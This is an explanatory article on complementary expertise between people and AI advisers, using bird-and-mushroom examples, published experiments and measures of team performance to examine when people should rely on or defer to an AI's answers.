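# Complementary expertise between people and AI systems, and its effect on reliance

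## What is complementary expertise?

A person and an AI system have complementary expertise when each is good at the kinds of cases where the other is weak. The idea is part of research on decision support, in which an AI system advises a person who makes the final decision, such as a radiologist reading a scan or a bank employee judging a loan application. Advice can help most on cases the person would otherwise get wrong, so it matters whether the AI is strong on those cases and whether the person follows its advice on them.

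Suppose a person has to name the species in 100 photographs, 50 of birds and 50 of mushrooms. Working alone, she names 90% of the birds and 50% of the mushrooms correctly. She can choose one of two AI systems to help her. The first gets 50% of the birds and 90% of the mushrooms right, so its expertise is complementary to hers. The second is as accurate as she is on each group, so its expertise overlaps with hers.

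| | Birds right (of 50) | Mushrooms right (of 50) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45 | 25 | 70% |
| Complementary AI | 25 | 45 | 70% |
| Overlapping AI | 45 | 25 | 70% |

All three score 70%, so someone choosing an assistant by overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either AI. But on the mushrooms, the complementary AI is right 45 times and she is right 25 times, while the overlapping AI does no better than she does. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) generalizes this with a mathematical model of a worker who combines an AI's signal with her own. In the model, training an AI to supply what the person lacks can make the pair more accurate even if the AI becomes no more accurate.

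"Expertise" here means only accuracy on a given kind of case. It does not require a credential or the ability to explain the answer.

Many profiles lie between the two in the table. *You Complete Me* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022) reports an experiment that varied the degree of complementarity, from "completely overlapping" to "perfectly complementary" expertise, in the words of Toyota Research Institute's summary of the paper. An AI that was right on 70% of birds and 70% of mushrooms would fall in the middle, 20 points better than the person on mushrooms and 20 points worse on birds. If the AI was right on 90% of both, the complementarity would be one-sided, because the AI would make up for her weakness on mushrooms but she would not be better than it on either kind.

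### Kinds of case and single cases

Whether a pair counts as overlapping or complementary can depend on how finely the kinds are divided. The person and the overlapping AI are each right on 25 mushrooms, but not necessarily the same 25. If she knows the mushrooms with pores and the AI is accurate on those with gills, the pair counts as complementary once mushrooms are split into those two kinds.

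Some researchers therefore compare the person and the AI case by case. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 25 invented decisions. The AI gets 12 right and the person gets a similar number, 10, but they are both right on only 2. The AI alone is right on 10, the person alone on 8, and neither on the remaining 5.

Human-AI pairs differ in how much their expertise is complementary. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) compared unassisted people's accuracy on each question with whether the AI's recommendation was correct. For beer reviews and questions from the American law-school admission test, people found some questions easy that the AI got wrong, and often erred on others that the AI got right. Amazon book reviews offered fewer questions of the first kind. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found only a few cases that one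 party could handle and the other could not, and attributed the modest gain of its human-AI teams, about 3 to 4%, to this. Even people with low skill can contribute, however. In a skin-cancer screening task, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) recruited novices who were right only 53% of the time on their own, but they were good at different cases from the AI.

The case-by-case count requires the correct answers, which is a drawback for understanding reliance. A person looking at a photograph can tell that it shows a mushroom, but not whether it is one of the items that only the AI gets right. When she decides whether to rely on the AI, she can act on differences in expertise between recognisable kinds of item, so experiments on complementary expertise usually vary expertise by kind.

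Complementary expertise is also distinct from complementary team performance, the hoped-for result in which the pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Usage varies, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* uses "complementarity" for the result. The two accuracy profiles in the table exist before anyone sees advice, and a pair with very different profiles can still perform badly together.

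### Missing information and missing skill

Hemmer and colleagues trace differences between a person and an AI to two sources. The first, which they call information asymmetry, is that one party has information the other lacks. An AI that reads X-rays works from the image, while the radiologist can also talk to the patient and read the medical record. The AI can have extra information too, as when a driving-assistance system uses lidar, a laser-based distance sensor whose data the driver never sees.

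The second source, capability asymmetry, exists even when a person and an AI system have the same information, because they process it differently. People can often learn a task after a few trials and draw on a lifetime of experience of the physical and social world. AI models generally need large amounts of training data, but they can process far more material quickly and detect small variations in it.

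In the example, the AI's advantage on mushrooms could come from information or from skill. Perhaps it has the place and date of each photograph and she does not. Or perhaps they both have only the photograph, and the AI separates two species by a detail of the gills that she doesn't know how to interpret. If she lacks the place and date, the designer can display them, and her accuracy may rise until she hardly needs the AI's label. A lack of skill is harder to fix, because showing her the same photograph again doesn't help. She must either learn to tell the species apart or accept the AI's answer for some reason other than her own inspection.

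Hemmer and colleagues tested each source of complementary expertise in a separate experiment. In one, people estimated the value of houses with help from an AI trained on tabular data, and could also see a photograph of the house that the AI did not use. In the other, people classified images with help from one of two AI models, one of which had abilities that differed more from people's than the other's did.

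### The usual experiment

Most experiments on complementary expertise follow a similar procedure, which Zhang and colleagues used in a task where participants identified shapes. The participant gives her own answer, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision, which may differ from both. She then learns whether she was right, whether the AI was right and, in some versions, how many bonus points she has earned. Over many rounds, this feedback lets her work out what the AI is good at. For many real decisions, people get no feedback or get it months later, which limits how far the results apply to settings such as clinics and offices.

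One photograph is enough to show why researchers need several words for what happens in these rounds. It shows a false chanterelle, and the AI labels it correctly. Four participants all finish with that label:

- Ruth had already written "false chanterelle" before she saw the AI's answer.
- Karim had written "chanterelle". The AI's answer made him look at the gills again, and he saw that it was right.
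- Olga had also written "chanterelle". She had no idea how to check, and took the AI's label because the AI had given it.
- Piet had arranged at the start for all mushrooms to go to the AI, and never looked at this one.

*Agreement* means that the final answer is the same as the AI's, whatever the reason, and all four people agreed with the AI. *Switching* means giving up a different first answer for the AI's, which only Karim and Olga did. *Reliance* is behaviour in which the AI's answer determines or changes the final one. It covers Karim, Olga and Piet but not Ruth, who would have given the same answer without the AI. *Deference* is a narrower term for adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without checking it independently. Olga deferred but Karim did not, although their recorded answers are identical. *Delegation*, which is Piet's arrangement, means handing a case to the other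 party without seeing its answer first.

*Trust* is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws on social-science literature that defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability when one is unsure of a partner's competence or intentions. Olga might well rate her trust in the AI as low. She followed its advice because her own guess was worth little, and even advice she doubted could be better than a guess. Ruth might rate her trust as high without having relied on the AI at all. Zhang and colleagues found that reliance rose with the AI's complementary expertise, but trust did not always rise too.

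Without the first answer, an experimenter could not tell Ruth from Olga. Asking for it may make a person slower to drop that answer, because she has committed herself to it. But the alternative is to use raw agreement with the AI, which is misleading when comparing an overlapping AI with a complementary one. In the example, the person and the overlapping AI are each wrong on only 5 of the 50 birds, so they agree on at least 40 before she sees any advice. The complementary AI is wrong on 25 birds, so she can agree with it on at most 30: the 25 it gets right, plus her own 5 errors if the AI makes the same ones. Raw agreement on birds would differ by at least 10 photographs between the two assistants even if she ignored both.

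Counting switches is not quite enough, since an AI that disagrees with her more often also gives her more occasions to switch. A fairer measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which she ends up with the AI's answer. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* describes earlier work that judges whether this rate is too high or too low by comparing people with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who weighs both answers as evidence of what is probably true. Overreliance is following the AI when one should not, and underreliance is failing to follow it when one should. Both ideas predate present-day AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997.

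An experimenter cannot distinguish Karim from Olga even by measuring the switch rate. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to know what each person did between seeing the advice and answering, or choose items that participants cannot check. Many studies report reliance and leave readers to infer whether participants deferred.

### Function allocation

The idea of dividing work between people and machines according to their different strengths goes back at least to the planning of air-traffic control after the Second World War. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked which tasks in a future control system people should perform and which machines should perform. Engineers came to call this problem function allocation.

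The psychologists who wrote the report credited people with sensitive eyes and ears, improvisation, judgment, inductive reasoning, and the ability to recognise a thing under changing conditions, such as one's own car in any light and from any angle. They judged machines better at fast and powerful movement, routine work, computation, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing several things at once. Some of these claims rested on experiments, but the psychologists admitted that others were little more than informed opinion. They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later.

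Fitts and colleagues also proposed that machines should monitor people rather than the reverse, because people become inattentive when a task leaves them inactive for long periods. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, wrote in his foreword that he expected disagreement on this and called for research to settle it. In many current arrangements, the AI produces answers and a person watches for the wrong ones, a job to which Fitts and colleagues thought people were poorly suited.

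The method behind the 1951 list has lasted better than the list itself. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, engineering psychologists still start from the goal of a system and predict, for each function, whether automation or a person will do it more reliably and economically. Complementary expertise also involves comparing strengths one kind of work at a time, but without assuming that one list can serve for all people and all machines. In the bird and mushroom example, both tasks are image recognition, which the 1951 list would have assigned entirely to people. The division of work in that example depends on the particular person and AI, and the same person would have no reason to hand over the mushrooms to the other AI in the table.

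### Transactive memory

In function allocation, a designer divides the labour, but people also divide it by themselves, as the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues described in the 1980s. In a long-established couple, for example, one partner may keep track of birthdays and the other of tax papers, and each remembers when to ask the other. Lewis and Herndon (2011) define such a transactive memory system as a shared division of cognitive labour in taking in, storing, retrieving and communicating information from different domains. Its core is a directory of who knows what, which is a form of metaknowledge (knowledge about one's own and others' knowledge).

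If the partner with the 90% score on mushrooms were a human friend, the person in the example would not need to learn about mushrooms herself. She would only need to know how good her friend is at mushrooms, and ideally the friend would know how good she is at birds. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* distinguishes accuracy, whether members are right about each other's expertise, from sharedness, whether they all have the same beliefs about who knows what. Members who are right about each other's expertise may still fail to use it well. Chen and colleagues cite classic studies in which groups focused on what every member already knew and neglected what only one of them could contribute.

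People seem to learn what an AI partner is good at much as they would with a colleague. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI and found that they had formed a working idea of which tasks suited it. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) cites a similar proposal by Hopf and colleagues that people include an AI in their transactive memory once it has shown sufficient mastery of a task. The same review describes a study of intensive-care teams with access to a diagnostic AI. Teams that used it as a source of knowledge spoke up more and produced more new hypotheses, but only if they were already high-performing.

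Regular AI users interviewed by Meske and colleagues reported that the AI picked up something of their background during a conversation but lost it when they opened a new one. They also always had to start the conversation themselves, whereas a colleague with relevant knowledge might come to them unasked. The sample is small, and the interviewees were describing their own habits. The loss of memory between conversations is also specific to particular products, and storing notes about the user would partly prevent it.

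The interviewees readily accepted the AI's rewording of material they had already vetted, but distrusted it when it supplied facts that were new to them. They felt less need to check what human colleagues told them, especially superiors. This is awkward for complementary expertise, because the facts a complementary partner can add are ones the person doesn't know, and she is least able to verify those. According to Chen and colleagues, one reason people check AI so much more is that it lacks the long-standing reputation, settled role and accountability that help people put a colleague's mistake in context.

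Applying the idea of transactive memory to people and AI systems also faces a philosophical objection. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* accepts that some groups of people function as distributed memory systems but denies that a person's use of the Internet extends her mind in the same way. An assistant that answers questions and adapts within a conversation may be closer to a group member than a search page is. The AI in the standard experiment is not very close, because it has no record of what the participant knows and gives the same label to everyone. She has to work out from the feedback, on her own, what each of them is good at.

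## How much can a team gain when its members know different things?

Suppose the person in the example knows what she and the AI are each good at. With the complementary AI, she can name the birds herself and take the AI's label for every mushroom. She gets 45 birds right and the AI gets 45 mushrooms right, so the team scores 90%, 20 percentage points more than either member alone. With the overlapping AI, dividing the photographs by kind gains nothing. Either member would get 45 birds and 25 mushrooms right, so the score stays at 70% however they divide the two kinds.

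Choosing between the two answers photograph by photograph could raise both scores. A perfect chooser would pick the correct name whenever at least one member has it, so the score would depend on how often both are wrong about the same photograph. If errors are independent within each kind, her misnaming a particular bird makes the AI neither more nor less likely to misname it. In that case, she and the complementary AI both miss a bird with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability is the same for a mushroom, so the perfect chooser scores 95%. She and the overlapping AI both miss a bird with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and a mushroom with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average is 0.13, so the perfect chooser scores 87%.

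| Expected result on 100 photographs | Complementary AI | Overlapping AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both members right | 45 | 53 |
| Only one member right | 50 | 34 |
| Neither right | 5 | 13 |
| Score of each member alone | 70% | 70% |
| Score when the team divides by kind | 90% | 70% |
| Score of a perfect chooser | 95% | 87% |

The perfect chooser does better than dividing the items by kind because the weaker member is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong. If the person names all the birds, the team gets wrong the two or three that she misnames and the complementary AI names correctly. The difference is larger with the overlapping AI, at 17 points, mainly because she and the AI are often right about different mushrooms.

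No real person choosing between the members' answers reaches these scores, because she would have to know the correct name already to pick it every time the members differ and one of them is right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make the same point about decisions in general in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, noting that the AI's prediction would be redundant if the truth were available when the decision was made.

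A real person has only clues, such as the kind of photograph or her own feeling of certainty. How much they are worth can be worked out. Let *s* be the share of photographs that only one member gets right, and *q* the share of those on which she picks the right answer. If both members have the same accuracy *a*, the team scores

*a* + *s*(*q* − ½).

With the complementary AI, *s* is 0.50. She can pick correctly on 45 of those 50 photographs just by knowing their kind, so *q* is 0.9 and the score is 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.90. With the overlapping AI, *s* is 0.34 and knowing the kind doesn't help her choose, so *q* is 0.5 and the score is 0.70. Complementary expertise therefore increases the number of photographs on which a good choice matters and makes the choice easier. The formula also implies that if she chooses worse than a coin toss, she loses more with the complementary AI than with the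 overlapping one.

The scores for dividing by kind don't depend on how the errors overlap, but the perfect chooser's scores assume that the errors are independent. If the errors overlap as much as the accuracy figures allow, the perfect chooser scores 90% and 70%, no better than dividing by kind. If they overlap as little as possible, it scores 100% with either AI.

### Potential and effect

A team achieves complementary team performance if it is more accurate than either of its members alone. This yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish a team that had little to gain from one that missed much of a large possible gain. Hemmer and colleagues therefore measure both how much a team could gain and how much it does gain.

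Their measures work for any kind of error, whether a wrong label or the number of dollars by which an estimate is off. Let *H*, *A* and *T* be the average errors of the person, the AI and the team, and let *h* and *a* now be the errors of the person and the AI on a single case. The team achieves complementary team performance if *T* is smaller than both *H* and *A*. The last column of the table applies the other measures to the 25 invented decisions from the previous section, where the AI made 13 errors and the person made 15. It gives error counts instead of averages.

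| Measure | Formula | 25 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity potential | min(*H*, *A*) | 13 |
| Inherent part | average of max(0, *a* − *h*) | 8 |
| Collaborative part | average of min(*a*, *h*) | 5 |
| Complementarity effect | min(*H*, *A*) − *T* | 4 |

The complementarity potential is the error of the better member, because a perfect team would have none. Its inherent part consists of the errors the better member could avoid by adopting the other's answer, here the 8 decisions that only the person got right. (The formula in the table is for an AI that is more accurate overall; if the person is more accurate, *a* and *h* change places.) A perfect chooser would remove all the errors in the inherent part and no others. The collaborative part is the error that would remain after that, here the 5 decisions that neither member got right. The two parts add up to the potential because,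 on any case, *a* equals max(0, *a* − *h*) plus min(*a*, *h*).

A team realises the collaborative part only when its members reach an answer that neither of them had. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer, when the growth is benign. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan influenced the AI's prediction, or the AI receives the patient's history, they may reach the right diagnosis together. The AI's label alone would seldom be enough.

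In the bird and mushroom example, the potential is 30 photographs with either AI. With the overlapping AI, 17 of these are inherent and 13 collaborative. With the complementary AI, 25 are inherent and 5 collaborative, so a person can achieve more of the potential just by choosing well between the two answers.

The complementarity effect is the gain the team makes over its better member. In the invented example, the team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI, which is 31% of the potential gain. Three of the gains come from adopting the person's correct answer, and these are the inherent effect. The team also gets 3 decisions right that both members got wrong alone, but gets 2 wrong that the AI alone would have got right. Hemmer and colleagues call the difference of 1 the collaborative effect. The name is a little misleading, because this figure also includes the losses when a person overrides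 a better partner. In an experiment where the AI is the stronger member, a negative collaborative effect mostly reflects good advice that people rejected.

### Missing information: the price of a house

In the first of their two experiments, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model on a data set of 15,474 houses, listed at between $195,000 and $2 million, to predict the price from the street, the city, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants then estimated the prices of 15 houses, each before and after seeing the AI's estimate and its uncertainty range. One group of 48 people also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have, while another group of 53 saw no photographs. Nobody learned the true prices during the 15 rounds.

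| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |

Both groups did slightly better than the AI, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group with photographs, at about 9%. The photographs gave people more to contribute, which raised the inherent potential. People also used a larger share of that potential, 45% instead of 34%. Hemmer and colleagues had thought that share might fall, since people who know they have more information than the AI might dismiss its advice.

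Photographs cut people's own error by about $51,000 but the team's error by only about $12,000, because the AI's estimate already corrected much of what people without photographs got wrong. The collaborative effect was negative in both groups, at −$11,483 and −$12,789, so people moved away from AI estimates that were closer to the truth and lost a good part of what they had gained.

The researchers created this difference in information by withholding the photographs from the model. A model that also took images as input might have removed the difference. The result is therefore more relevant when a system has no practical way of getting the information, such as what a patient says during an examination.

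### Missing skill: distorted pictures

In the second experiment, the person and the AI had the same information. Participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes, such as dog, car or airplane, with help from one of two image classifiers. Hemmer and colleagues trained the baseline classifier in the ordinary way. For the complementary classifier, they added people's answers to the training data to encourage correct answers on the pictures that people find difficult. They then chose 15 test pictures on which each classifier made 4 errors, though on different pictures.

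After exclusions, 76 people worked with the baseline AI and 68 with the complementary one. The procedure was the same as for the houses, except that participants saw the AI's label without any indication of how uncertain the AI was. The table shows the average number of wrong answers per participant, calculated from the published error rates.

| Wrong answers out of 15 | Baseline AI | Complementary AI |
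|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| AI alone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both wrong | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Team | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Both teams beat both of their members, but the team with the complementary AI made 41% fewer errors than the other.

The row for shared errors shows that people's errors and an AI's can't be assumed to be independent. If they had been independent for the baseline AI, both would have been wrong on about 1.2 of the 15 pictures. Both were wrong on 3.0, presumably because a badly distorted picture is hard for either. Even someone who always chose the correct answer when one of the two had it could have scored no more than 80% with the baseline AI, compared with 98% with the complementary one.

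With the complementary AI, there were on average 3.7 pictures that only the participant had right. People kept the right answer on 3.3 of them, or 89% of the inherent potential, compared with 58% with the baseline AI. Hemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that people continued to treat the AI as a partner for the difficult pictures, even after they had seen it fail on easy ones.

But because the AI was the stronger member, the 89% measures how well people corrected it, which they could do by trusting what they saw. The pictures that only the AI got right show how well people relied on it, and there were about 4.1 of these per participant. The negative collaborative effect amounts to a net loss of 1.5 pictures. People were evidently better at rejecting the AI's mistakes on pictures they could recognise than at accepting its help on pictures they could not.

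The choice of test pictures also limits what the experiment shows. On the full test set, the complementary classifier had an error rate of 33.75%, compared with 26.66% for the other classifier. Training it to suit its human partners had lowered its accuracy by about 7 points, but the researchers removed this difference from the comparison by picking 15 pictures on which the classifiers tied. Their result shows that complementary skill helps when accuracy is equal, but leaves open whether the benefit would outweigh the lost accuracy across all the pictures.

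### Does choosing well count as complementarity?

In the example, the person divides the photographs by kind, so every final answer is either hers or the AI's, and the team gains 20 points. Yet Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team that always adopts one of its members' answers can never achieve complementarity, regardless of the task or how good the members are.

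On each case, the team's error equals the error of the member it followed, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two members' errors. The team's average error therefore cannot be lower than the average of those smaller errors.

This is consistent with the 90%, because Ferrario compares the team with a different baseline. The usual baseline is the smaller of the two members' average errors, min(*H*, *A*). Ferrario instead takes the smaller error on each case, min(*a*, *h*), and averages those, which gives the error of the perfect chooser. In the example, each member makes 30 errors, the division by kind makes 10 and the perfect chooser makes 5. Dividing by kind therefore gains 30 − 10 = 20 points by the usual definition and 5 − 10 = −5 by Ferrario's. The perfect chooser gains 25 points by the usual definition and zero by Ferrario's, as he also shows with his own example.

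In Hemmer and colleagues' terms, a team passes the stricter test only if its effect is larger than the whole inherent potential. To do this, it must solve more cases that neither member could solve alone than it loses by choosing the wrong member's answer.

Whether a team can do better than both of its members depends on the kind of answer. With numerical estimates, a compromise can be more accurate than either original estimate. If the AI values a house at $600,000, the person values it at $450,000, and the true price is $500,000, their average of $525,000 is closer than either. Ferrario works out the best weights for such compromises and finds that they help when the person's estimate differs from the AI's in the direction of the truth. If both estimates are too high, no weighted average beats the better one. In the house-price experiment, the final figures for 3 of the 15 houses were on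 average more accurate than both the people's own estimates and the AI's.

When the members state probabilities for a single yes-or-no question, a compromise can't be more accurate than the better of the two. Suppose a mole is cancerous, and the person puts the probability of cancer at 60% while the AI puts it at 80%. Any figure between the two is at best as good as the AI's. Ferrario proves that no rule that stays between the members' probabilities can pass his test under the standard ways of scoring them. To pass, the team would have to go beyond both figures, which can be reasonable if the two rely on separate evidence. In the mole example, the odds are 3 to 2 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1, or about 86%, if the evidence is independent and cancer was as likely as not to begin with. But multiplying the odds also exaggerates mistakes the two share. In Ferrario's simulations, a few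 confident errors could outweigh many small improvements.

Ferrario considers both definitions legitimate. He thinks the average is sufficient when overall performance is what matters and the realistic alternative is to use one member for every case. He recommends the case-by-case standard where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis, court decisions and the monitoring of safety-critical systems. He argues that the average can hide waste. A team with an average error of 1 counts as a success if each member alone averages 2, even if in every case one of them had an answer with no error.

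That is a good reason to use the stricter measure when asking how much available knowledge a team wasted. The stricter measure is a poor guide to which assistant to adopt, even in medicine, because a hospital can choose between the doctor, the AI and the two together, but it cannot employ a perfect chooser. Ferrario's score can also fall as a team improves, because more complementary members make the perfect chooser better too. Calculated from the published error rates for the distorted pictures, the score is about −4 points for the team with the baseline AI and about −13 for the team with the complementary AI, although the second team made far fewer mistakes. The same reversal occurs with the house prices. The average is the better standard for comparing assistants, and "complementary team performance" refers to it from here on.

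Complementary team performance has limits as a measure, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. Two very inaccurate members can achieve it by being slightly less inaccurate together. A team may gain on average while doing worse for some group of patients or applicants, and the measure leaves out the extra time and effort the team needed. It also can't be computed until the correct answers are known, so it describes past cases and can't guide a person's decision on the next one. Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of such gains as one piece of evidence among others that a team is reliable at a task, and would have researchers report the time and effort the gains required.

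### Why most teams fall short of the AI

Experiments have mostly failed to produce complementary team performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Hemmer and colleagues conclude from earlier work that people generally do better with a strong AI than without one, but that in the vast majority of cases the team still does worse than the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues make a similar point, citing a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Teams can outperform people working alone, but it is hard for them to outperform both members, which the meta-analysis calls "human-AI synergy". These experiments used systems from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how accurate AI is now.

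A more accurate AI does not by itself make the team more likely to outperform both its members. In the previous section's one-sided case, the AI was right on 90% of both birds and mushrooms. Its help can raise the person's accuracy from 70% to 90%, but the AI scores 90% alone. Dividing the photographs by kind adds nothing to that, because she is no better than the AI on either kind. To improve on the AI, she has to overrule it on the right photographs. If errors are independent within each kind, only she is right on 7 photographs and only the AI is right on 27. She must choose correctly on more than 27 of these 34, or 79%, for the team to do better than the AI. If the two were equally accurate, she would only need to choose correctly on more than 50% of such photographs.

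The skin-cancer study in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* is a real example of this. Fifty people without medical training judged whether 15 moles were cancerous, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict. The AI was right about 12 of the moles (80%), and its help raised the participants' accuracy from 53% to 67%. They would have been more accurate overall if they had copied the AI every time.

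Yet most of the novices were right on two of the three moles that the AI got wrong. The AI classified one, a melanoma, as benign with 94% confidence, but 86% of the novices recognised it as cancer. It classified another, a harmless mole, as cancer, but 74% of the novices judged it correctly. On the third, 88% made the same mistake as the AI.

Caution may partly explain the novices' success with the melanoma. The researchers had told them that only a fifth of cases were cancer, but the novices answered "cancer" 59% of the time, and someone who often says "cancer" will catch cancers that an AI misses. Caution cannot explain their success with the harmless mole, which most of them called harmless despite this tendency. Still, the evidence that novices had something to add consists of only two pictures.

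The published counts also show how much the team could have gained. The novice and the AI disagreed in 375 of the 750 judgments. Since there were only two possible answers, one of them was right each time. The novice was right in 86 of these cases and the AI in 289. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have given the team a score of 91%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. To do better than the AI, the novices had to choose correctly in more than 77% of the disagreements, but they did so in only about half.

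When novices and the AI agreed, the novices changed their answer in only 6 of 375 judgments, although 64 of the shared answers were wrong.

The AI's advice raised the team's accuracy on every mole the AI got right and lowered it on every mole the AI got wrong. The novices received no feedback between moles, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to doubt, apart from some form of confidence information that three of the four groups saw.

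## When is it right to defer to an AI on something one does not know?

With the complementary AI, the person in the example does best to accept its label for every mushroom and keep her own for every bird. The general rule is to defer to the AI on the kinds of cases where its expected accuracy is higher than one's own. She has to base that expectation on what she knows when she decides, because she learns the correct name later or not at all.

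The rule compares accuracy on all mushrooms, although she has to choose only when she and the AI disagree. This doesn't change whom she should follow, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong add equally to their scores. The more accurate one must therefore also be right more often when only one of them is. If errors are independent within each kind, the AI alone is right on an average of 22.5 mushrooms and she alone on 2.5. The difference of 20 equals the difference between their scores of 45 and 25.

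To apply the rule, she has to know:

- what kind of case she is looking at
- how accurate she is on that kind
- how accurate the AI is on that kind, since its overall score of 70% tells her nothing about mushrooms in particular.

She doesn't need exact figures, only to know whether she or the AI is more accurate. But if she overrates her own skill with mushrooms, she will keep her own answers when she should defer to the AI.

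Sorting cases by type helps a person decide when to defer to an AI only if the AI's errors follow a pattern she can recognise. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish these systematic errors from random ones. When an AI errs at random, nobody can tell its mistakes from its correct answers, so she should follow it always or never, depending on which of them is more accurate on average.

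### Costs and checks

Comparing a person's accuracy with an AI's is enough to decide whether to defer only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose a forager has to sort 50 mushrooms into edible and poisonous. On her own she makes 25 errors, all of them edible mushrooms she throws away. The AI makes only 5 errors, but while four of them are edible mushrooms thrown away, the fifth is a poisonous mushroom she would eat. She should still rely on her own judgment if being poisoned is worse than losing 21 more edible mushrooms.

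In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare expected payoffs instead of expected accuracy. Expected payoffs also reflect how much a wrong choice matters. If a person and the AI are almost equally likely to be right, it makes little difference whom the person follows.

A person who can check the AI's answer may not need to defer at all. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI only 10%, but the AI's explanations let both people see at once whether its answer is correct. They accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves, which raises Avery's accuracy to 82% and Blake's to 55%. Under a simple rule of deferring only to a more accurate AI, neither would follow this one. Yet both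 gain from looking at its suggestions, because rejecting a wrong one does not lower their accuracy.

In practice, checking an AI's answer takes time or money. If a person would otherwise accept the AI's label for every mushroom, and one label in ten is wrong, then a check that always gives the right name is worth up to a tenth of the harm an error would cause them.

The rule also assumes that there is a correct answer. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, in which case there is no accuracy to compare.

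### Measuring reliance

Raw agreement with the AI can't show whether people apply the rule, because it differs between the two assistants even when the person ignores both. If errors are independent within each kind and the person and the AI never give the same wrong name, the person agrees with the overlapping AI on 53% of photographs and with the complementary one on 45%.

The switch rate avoids this problem but has another. The table shows five ways of using the complementary AI, under the same assumptions.

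| What the person does | Agreement | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 45% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Follows it on mushrooms only | 72.5% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows it on birds only | 72.5% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 72.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

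Someone who follows the AI only where it is strong scores 90%, while someone who follows it only where it is weak scores 50%. Both have the same agreement and switch rate, because neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do, both of which need the person's first answer:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she adopts the AI's answer, out of all cases in which her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.
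- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she keeps her answer, out of all cases in which her first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

They leave out cases in which the AI confirms her first answer. If she keeps it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she switches to a different answer, she has relied on neither.

The policies in the table score differently on the two measures, but even the best policy based on the kind of photograph does not reach 100%. On average, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right on 25 photographs, 22.5 of them mushrooms and 2.5 birds. She follows the AI only on the mushrooms, so her relative AI reliance is 22.5 out of 25, or 90%. She alone is right on an average of 22.5 birds and 2.5 mushrooms, and she keeps her answer only on the birds, so her relative self-reliance is also 90%. To do better, she would have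 to know which few birds and mushrooms are exceptions. Schemmer and colleagues regard 100% on both measures as a theoretical goal, since people can't detect random errors.

Good judgment can also produce a low score on one measure. With the one-sided AI that is right on 90% of both birds and mushrooms, she should follow the AI every time if the kind of photograph is her only clue. Her relative self-reliance is then zero, but she loses only the 7 photographs that she alone gets right and gains the 27 that only the AI gets right.

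Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when it leads to complementary team performance. That threshold works poorly in this case. By always following the one-sided AI, she scores 90%, which only equals the AI's score, so her reliance counts as inappropriate even though no other policy by kind would have served her better.

Combining the two measures into one number can also rank a worse policy above a better one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which studied advice from large language models, divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. For the best policy by kind, the ratio is 90% to 10%, or 9. A person who follows only 10% of the correct advice and 1% of the wrong advice gets a higher ratio, 10, but scores only about 72%.

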